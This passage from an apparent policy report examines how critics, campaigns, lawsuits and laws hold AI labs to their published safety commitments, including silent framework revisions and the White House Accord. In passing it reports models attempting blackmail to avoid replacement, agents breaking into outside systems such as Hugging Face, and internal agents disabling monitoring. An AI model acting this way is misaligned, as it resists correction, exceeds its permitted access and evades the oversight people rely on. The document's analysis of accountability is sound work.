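A small firm could fix this fairly cheaply. METR has drafted an example safety framework for developers below the frontier, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The firm could adapt it, run a few tests for dangerous abilities before each release and publish the results, including the bad ones. A frontier lab would find that example harder to dismiss than a demand from a company that had published nothing.

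## Holding labs to their published promises

A published promise, such as Altman's pledge on evaluators, lets outsiders judge a lab by a standard it chose for itself. Companies signed the Seoul commitments publicly, so METR could name those that then published no framework.

### From promise to lever

To use a promise in this way, somebody first has to keep a copy, because labs rewrite their policies and sometimes replace a file without changing its name or version number. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, runs a website called AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. A critic then has to turn the promise into a question with a yes or no answer. For example, anyone can check whether a lab published a report with a new model, but a promise to "test responsibly" is too vague for anyone to show that the lab broke it. Finally, the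 critic compares the promise with what the lab did and tells people whose opinions the lab cares about.

A promise raises D in the disclosure inequality, which is the damage a lab suffers if people learn it hid something. A lab that promises a safety report and doesn't publish it has broken its word as well as being secretive.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scores all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed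 it had done what it promised, so leaks and press reports did not count.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%.

These scores measure public evidence more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another may have kept that promise without saying so. Apple also had only five months to act. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have had reasons not to publish, such as security. They recommend that future commitments be more specific, suit each company's business and require a public report, for example six months after signing. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the commitments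 changed anything.

### Changes that nobody announced

Labs keep rewriting their safety frameworks, but Wang and colleagues treated the promises as fixed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu collected all 43 public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with the developers' explanations of their revisions. Zhu then compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how binding it was.

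For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. Developers had explained eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. A reader could not have identified 252 of them (64%) from the explanations. For 134 of these, the developer had at least mentioned the general area, for example by announcing that its safeguards had become less prescriptive. It had not mentioned the other 118 (30% of the total) at all.

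Google DeepMind's policy had a threshold for AI that speeds up research, defined as acceleration from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number, though Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but the next version of its policy left outside testing to the company's discretion. OpenAI listed twelve changes in that version, but not this one.

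| Revision | Material changes | Changes a reader could not identify | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
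| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No explanation published | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Readers could not have identified 70% of these weakenings from what developers disclosed, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, though, and counting them brings weakenings down to just under half of all changes.

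Zhu does not claim that labs hide weakened commitments on purpose, since the people who write the explanations may be proudest of what they added. Meta's revision fits an innocent explanation, because at least 30 of the changes Meta failed to identify were new commitments, which would have made the company look better.

One weakness of the method is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass and did the reliability checks, so one lab's product helped to grade that lab and its competitors. The models and Zhu often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, but rarely about whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

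Zhu wants developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic comes closest, because it has published redlines (marked-up copies showing every edit) for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest.

### Campaigns over broken promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every significant new model, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it assessed risks. Google described the release as experimental. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

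On 29 August, 60 British members of Parliament and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed schedule. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. In September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported continuing worries that Google's new way of releasing models let it avoid those commitments.

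Google never admitted a breach, but when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks. The letter may have helped, though EU rules for new models had also taken effect in August. The demand was easy to meet, since publishing a card on time takes Google little effort.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

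OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work by itself over long periods, and that the framework's wording on this was ambiguous. It had no definitive test for that ability, but thought the substitutes it used showed that the model lacked it. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and explained its reading only when it released a model the sentence might cover. A promise doesn't restrict a lab much if the lab can settle ambiguities in its own favour at that point. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the text before the release.

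The third campaign concerned outside researchers' access to models. In their 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Yet their terms of service still prohibited much of the testing this required, and researchers who tried to get past a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven leading developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

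Most of what labs have offered since is narrower. In August 2024 Anthropic announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a method that could defeat its safeguards across many dangerous subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that got past GPT-5's biology safeguards. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and OpenAI's participants signed nondisclosure agreements. These programs help a lab fix its model, but the lab still chooses the testers and hears the results first. The letter's signatories wanted people to be able to test models without being chosen by a lab, and to publish what they found.

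### "Not a safe AI company"

Those campaigns each cited a particular promise, but the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, challenged Anthropic's reputation as a whole. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

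About 80 people signed at first, and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* put the number above 1,000 within a week. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence. Nate Soares, who wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed this breadth partly to vague wording and thought some signatures needed qualifying. Verdon, for example, objects that Anthropic might impose safety requirements on everyone else. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it.

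Some people had the opposite reasons for not signing. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the wording too strong. Hendrycks wrote that numerous safety groups had told him privately that they agreed but could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. The Center for AI Safety exaggerates when it describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the only funder of the field, but Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and few charities would want to offend them. Bak-Coleman raised a similar worry about METR's donors.

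The evidence for the charges varies in strength.

The charge about self-improvement is based mainly on Anthropic's own words. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* points out that the company's leaders have called the process dangerous, while its share-sale filing calls it a "virtuous cycle".

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic resisted California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without endorsing it. In 2025 Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Critics say it supports rules it already meets.

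The charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is partly right. The company announced the main change, the end of its commitment to pause, and explained it at length. But Zhu found that a reader of that explanation could not have identified 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### The commitment to pause

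Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop, even if its rivals carried on.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and judged that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts and to publish a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some former commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will "strive to advance" them but does not promise to follow them alone.

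Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful lab could leave the most dangerous models to the others. But if all five labs adopted the same condition and were roughly level, none would think itself far enough ahead to slow down. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition in 2023, when it was getting credit for the promise. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a company should answer for making promises it was bound to break, even if breaking them was right.

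Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the revision was not a U-turn. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the November statement when The National asked (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), but Amodei had already answered many of the same complaints in October. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's mission, including the new policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei accepted that some of these, including the draft bill, could have been handled better, but he defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

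Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had its most capable class of models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. Its biology safeguards block so many harmless questions that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. He added that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

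These are real sacrifices, but they don't resolve the complaint, because a company can voluntarily make many of them and still leave outsiders unable to predict when it would stop. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, he wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic had at least tried to specify the evidence that would trigger a pause.

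The statement also did not hurt the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Exame noted that the statement contained no specific request to investors. A demand that Anthropic restore one named commitment, or publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0 showing the changes, would have been harder to ignore.

### Does criticism teach labs to promise less?

Anthropic's critics built their case mostly from material the company itself had supplied. They could quote its warnings, compare its policies and cite its risk reports. A lab that had warned of nothing would have given them much less to use. The worry is that other labs will conclude they should disclose less.

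Suppose a promise earns a lab 10 points of goodwill and the lab has a 30% chance of breaking it. If breaking it loses the lab 20 points, the expected loss is 6, and the lab makes the promise. If critics get better at publicising broken promises and the loss rises to 40, the expected loss is 12, and the lab is better off saying nothing. But if critics also attack labs that promise nothing, and those labs lose 5 points, making the promise is again the better choice, since its average net loss is only 2. Critics who attack only broken promises will therefore discourage labs from making the promises that are hardest to keep, such as a promise to pause.

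Much of the evidence suggests that labs do suffer for being open. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, and news coverage around the world treated this as a story about Claude. The next month, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Anyone who had seen only the first headlines would have thought that only Anthropic had this problem.

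In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears for AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

The November statement singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Two of the signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first in July. The criticism and the ranking are compatible, since a company can be the best of a bad group.

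Disclosing late can also do surprisingly little damage to a lab's reputation. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and reported three break-ins by Claude. Google disclosed only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked, that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. KTVU lists the two cases a few lines apart and mentions the newspaper's inquiry, but a hurried reader would think about as badly of one lab as of the other.

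But Anthropic kept publishing embarrassing material after the blackmail story, including the risk reports that METR later criticised. Some rivals followed its example by writing safety frameworks. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some companies also later built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons.

Amodei also thinks openness helps with hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Even so, a rival has an incentive to act when several people it wanted to hire give the same reason for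 declining.

The Center for AI Safety believes that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" and has received relatively little criticism from safety groups. If so, Anthropic's openness has done more to protect it than to harm it, at least among people who follow the subject closely.

It's also hard to blame criticism for labs withdrawing their promises. Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Promises to pause also became harder to keep as models approached the thresholds, which would have tempted labs to drop them even without outside scrutiny. xAI had much less of a safety reputation for critics to attack, yet 43 of the 88 material changes in its four revisions weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

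Anthropic's revision of its promises in February suggests a more limited effect. The company withdrew a promise about what it would do and added promises about what it would publish. This helped outsiders who want information. But a risk report matters more if a bad result obliges the lab to stop, and the revision made that obligation much weaker.

### Labs with less reputation to lose

Meta's record suggests that pressure can influence even a lab that never claimed to be especially careful, so it does not work only by exposing hypocrisy. Meta had not built its name on safety, but its 2026 framework contained 57 new commitments, far more than any other revision that Zhu examined, and its grade from the Future of Life Institute improved. New laws may explain part of this.

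Mistral, which came last in the same index, told Axios that the test penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with whatever safety controls they need. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral is right that customers can control an open model in ways that Anthropic's customers can't control Claude. But customers can't add controls to a copy that someone else has downloaded for harmful purposes, and the argument doesn't explain why METR found no safety framework from Mistral.

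xAI has mostly ignored its critics. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed. The new version appeared in August, and it weakened, removed or moved 17 of the draft's commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7. xAI published no explanation of the changes, then or with any later revision. Because Zhu's measure compares a lab's changes with its own explanation of them, xAI is the only frontier lab for which it gives no score.

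## How law strengthens or replaces private pressure

xAI could miss its own deadline for a safety framework in 2025 because it risked only criticism. Under California's SB 53 it would now risk a fine as well. Its parent company, SpaceX, would hardly notice $1 million, but a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents, which no open letter can do.

Law can help outsiders before anyone goes to court. A lab may agree to a request because it expects lawmakers to demand the same thing soon, and a legal duty on labs to report incidents produces facts that outsiders could not get by asking. Government can also make outsiders' work harder, for example by accepting a vague promise from a lab that makes stricter demands look unnecessary.

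### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What a lab has to reveal | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, critical incidents, risks from internal use | The public sees the first two, the state the rest |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing, unless the lab chooses to have an audit | The lab, and perhaps a court |
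| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework, the state the incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, a yearly audit | The public sees redacted versions, the government more |
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | In force since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office |

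The definitions in these rules limit what labs must disclose. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, defined in the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of whether to extend incident reporting to other losses of control, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

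Article 55 obliges companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that was never put on the market, although OpenAI may still have had to report the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

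SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Grossman assumed that firms' disclosures are honest. Outsiders can check few of a lab's safety claims, so the ban helps make that assumption hold for labs, though they can still be vague.

The same law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to managers with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it would probably not protect an employee fired for telling METR too much, which is roughly the reason Korbak says OpenAI gave for firing him.

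California's newer laws regulate the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's controls satisfy state law, and registration should open in 2027. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not have any financial or other interest that would reasonably be thought to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The 12-month rule addresses part of Bak-Coleman's complaint about evaluators who had recently worked for labs, although he favors a longer period.

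### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would do much more. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with a developer's size. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual independent audit and would have to publish a redacted report. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for defying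 a suspension.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire, in which it has invested. It could hire Accenture only if their joint business group did not count as a financial interest.

A developer that materially changed its safety framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. This would only partly solve the problem Zhu found, because the developer could justify the change in general terms without listing what it had weakened.

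The bill would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

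### Conceding before the law arrives

A lab gains less by refusing a request if it expects a law to force it to comply anyway. Suppose the drawbacks of letting in evaluators amount to 20 points for a lab, and the lab expects a 60% chance that a law will soon require it. Refusing avoids those drawbacks only if no law comes, so it is worth 8 points on average, apart from whatever the lab gains by delay. If agreeing now would earn the lab 10 points of goodwill or influence over the eventual rule, agreeing is the better choice. With only a 20% chance of a law, refusing would be worth 16 points and the lab would refuse.

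OpenAI's response to California's AI laws fits this pattern. In 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped draft SB 53, alleged that the company had asked Governor Newsom to gut the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it had only commented on how to fit the bill with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). In September 2026, with the Hugging Face attack still in the news, OpenAI supported both of the state's audit bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

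OpenAI gave up little by doing this. Neither law requires labs to be audited, and OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed them. A national law could also spare it from different rules in each state, which were the main worry of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed both bills. Still, OpenAI was now asking for binding rules, and outsiders can hold it to that position when Congress takes up the details.

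SB 813 gives labs a further reason to accept audits voluntarily. If someone sues a lab over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A lab that expects lawsuits may therefore want an audit as evidence, even if its customers never ask for one.

On 18 September Newsom also ordered officials to study whether verifiers should work on site at frontier labs. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, the day OpenAI signed its agreements with embedded evaluators. The order may have encouraged OpenAI to finish the negotiations, but Altman had already promised on 12 September to embed evaluators.

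### What subpoenas can bring out

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI's assurances misled the public about the safety of its testing, and that the company created a public nuisance, conduct that endangers a whole community (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

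Before suing OpenAI, Bonta's office subpoenaed the company around the start of October for information on cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta complained that OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times.

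The exchange still gave the public a number to ask about, since Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Bonta cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal.

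Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said a judge could order better monitoring (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also thought that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery might even reach the traces that Delangue asked for in July, or the instructions that OpenAI left out of its report. However, courts often seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before much comes out.

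The fines would matter little. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he named would owe $400,000 together. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more than the fines.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Other labs have indeed disclosed break-ins by their agents. Bonta uses OpenAI's voluntary reports against it, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should write less down. The best answer is a reporting duty for every lab, because staying quiet would then also be illegal. Delangue now wants the law to make companies publish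 their agents' traces.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair and deceptive practices. The investigation began before the Hugging Face attack became public, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that other organisations would receive demands later.

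If those organisations include evaluators, the FTC could obtain reports that the public has seen only with redactions, such as METR's November study of Anthropic. But the agency normally keeps such documents confidential unless it brings a case, and Myrow notes that these investigations can take years. Congress could act faster and more publicly. Democrats have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January they will control the committees that issue subpoenas.

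Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, and Alabama's attorney general has since sent a subpoena. OpenAI therefore cannot lawfully discard this evidence while other cases are pending, even if those states never sue.

Labs can use subpoenas against outsiders, too. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI demanded Calvin's communications with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a similar demand for communications with journalists and other advocacy groups. Kwon said that OpenAI was looking for links to Musk or to competitors. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. Legal fees take up a far larger share of a small nonprofit's budget than of a frontier lab's. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the tactic "doesn't seem great".

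### The White House Accord

The labs made their broadest promise about outside auditors to the White House. The Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September, commits each company to four measures:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
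- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The auditor clause leaves out most of what the evaluators asked for in their letter eleven days earlier. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four measures requires a company to publish its auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, so companies can choose both.

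According to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Western Journal, the auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, a lab could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

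On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

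Auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards, but must be hired a month before those standards are due. An auditor could use that month to press for stricter standards, though this would mean challenging the client that had just hired it.

By early December the labs had done little under the Accord because none of the dates it set had arrived. OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to it, although Altman's promise predated the Accord.

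The Accord's one real advantage for outsiders is that it covers xAI, a lab they had mostly failed to influence. xAI's parent company has now agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. On 1 January journalists can ask all six companies who their auditor is and what it is allowed to see, and report any refusal to answer.

The main danger is that the Accord replaces something stronger. The Indian Express reported that the White House meeting produced no movement towards new regulation. A lab that has hired an auditor on its own terms can tell a customer or a senator that it already has independent oversight, and few will ask how much the auditor saw. The companies' 2023 commitments to the Biden administration at least included public reporting, which Wang and colleagues could score.

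So far the Accord has not satisfied regulators. News of the FTC investigation broke the next day, California sued seven weeks later, and Trahan was making her bill stricter in November. There is no clear example yet of a lab citing the Accord to turn down an evaluator or a customer. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, so lawmakers can use the Accord as a starting point.

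### A review that smaller developers could not read

The White House set up a voluntary process for the government to review powerful models before release. It finished the framework on 1 August 2026 but kept it private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the rules that week. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the previews.

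More than 25 organisations then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes an unusual coalition that included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The coalition argued that secrecy could entrench the biggest labs, because a company that knows what a review covers can prepare for it while others have to guess.

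Secrecy also weakens outside pressure on the big labs. If a lab announces that its model has been through government review, customers cannot tell whether the review was demanding, smaller developers cannot offer to meet the same standard, and watchdogs cannot check whether the lab met it.

The best argument against publishing the framework, given by The Next Web, is that it would show attackers what the government checks and what it misses. That justifies withholding the tests, but not who does the review, how long it takes or which models it covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. Unlike a letter, which the White House can ignore, a lawsuit can result in a court ordering the government to release documents.

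### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Outsiders also want the labs to cooperate on safety, but antitrust law may discourage the labs from doing so. It restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, whatever their purpose. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, lists four antitrust concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing competitively sensitive information.

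The antitrust risk varies with what the labs do together. If two labs warn each other about a flaw that lets agents escape from tests, rivals and customers would have trouble showing that the warning harmed them. An agreement to pause training once models cross a danger threshold is much riskier, because it directly limits what the labs produce. Swapping details of safety training falls in between, since they may reveal how a lab builds its products.

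Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the labs would win. After Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, plaintiffs filed antitrust suits alleging that the labs had coordinated to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm warns that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise the same concern.

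Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. Guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department already lets companies ask whether it would challenge a specific plan, but its answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

Felstead also suggests new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. Someone who proves an antitrust injury can normally recover three times the loss, but under one of these laws, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notified the government of their joint research in advance owe only the loss itself. For $100 million of harm, they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Congress could extend similar protection to joint safety tests and incident reports without covering agreements on prices or release dates.

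Evaluators can reduce the risk without a new law. Each lab can give confidential information to an evaluator that publishes combined findings, as METR did with four labs in the spring, so the labs learn little about each other's methods. But evaluators compete for the labs' work, so an agreement among them to refuse certain contract terms might look like an illegal boycott. Each evaluator could more safely decide on its own to follow a published standard such as AEF-1.
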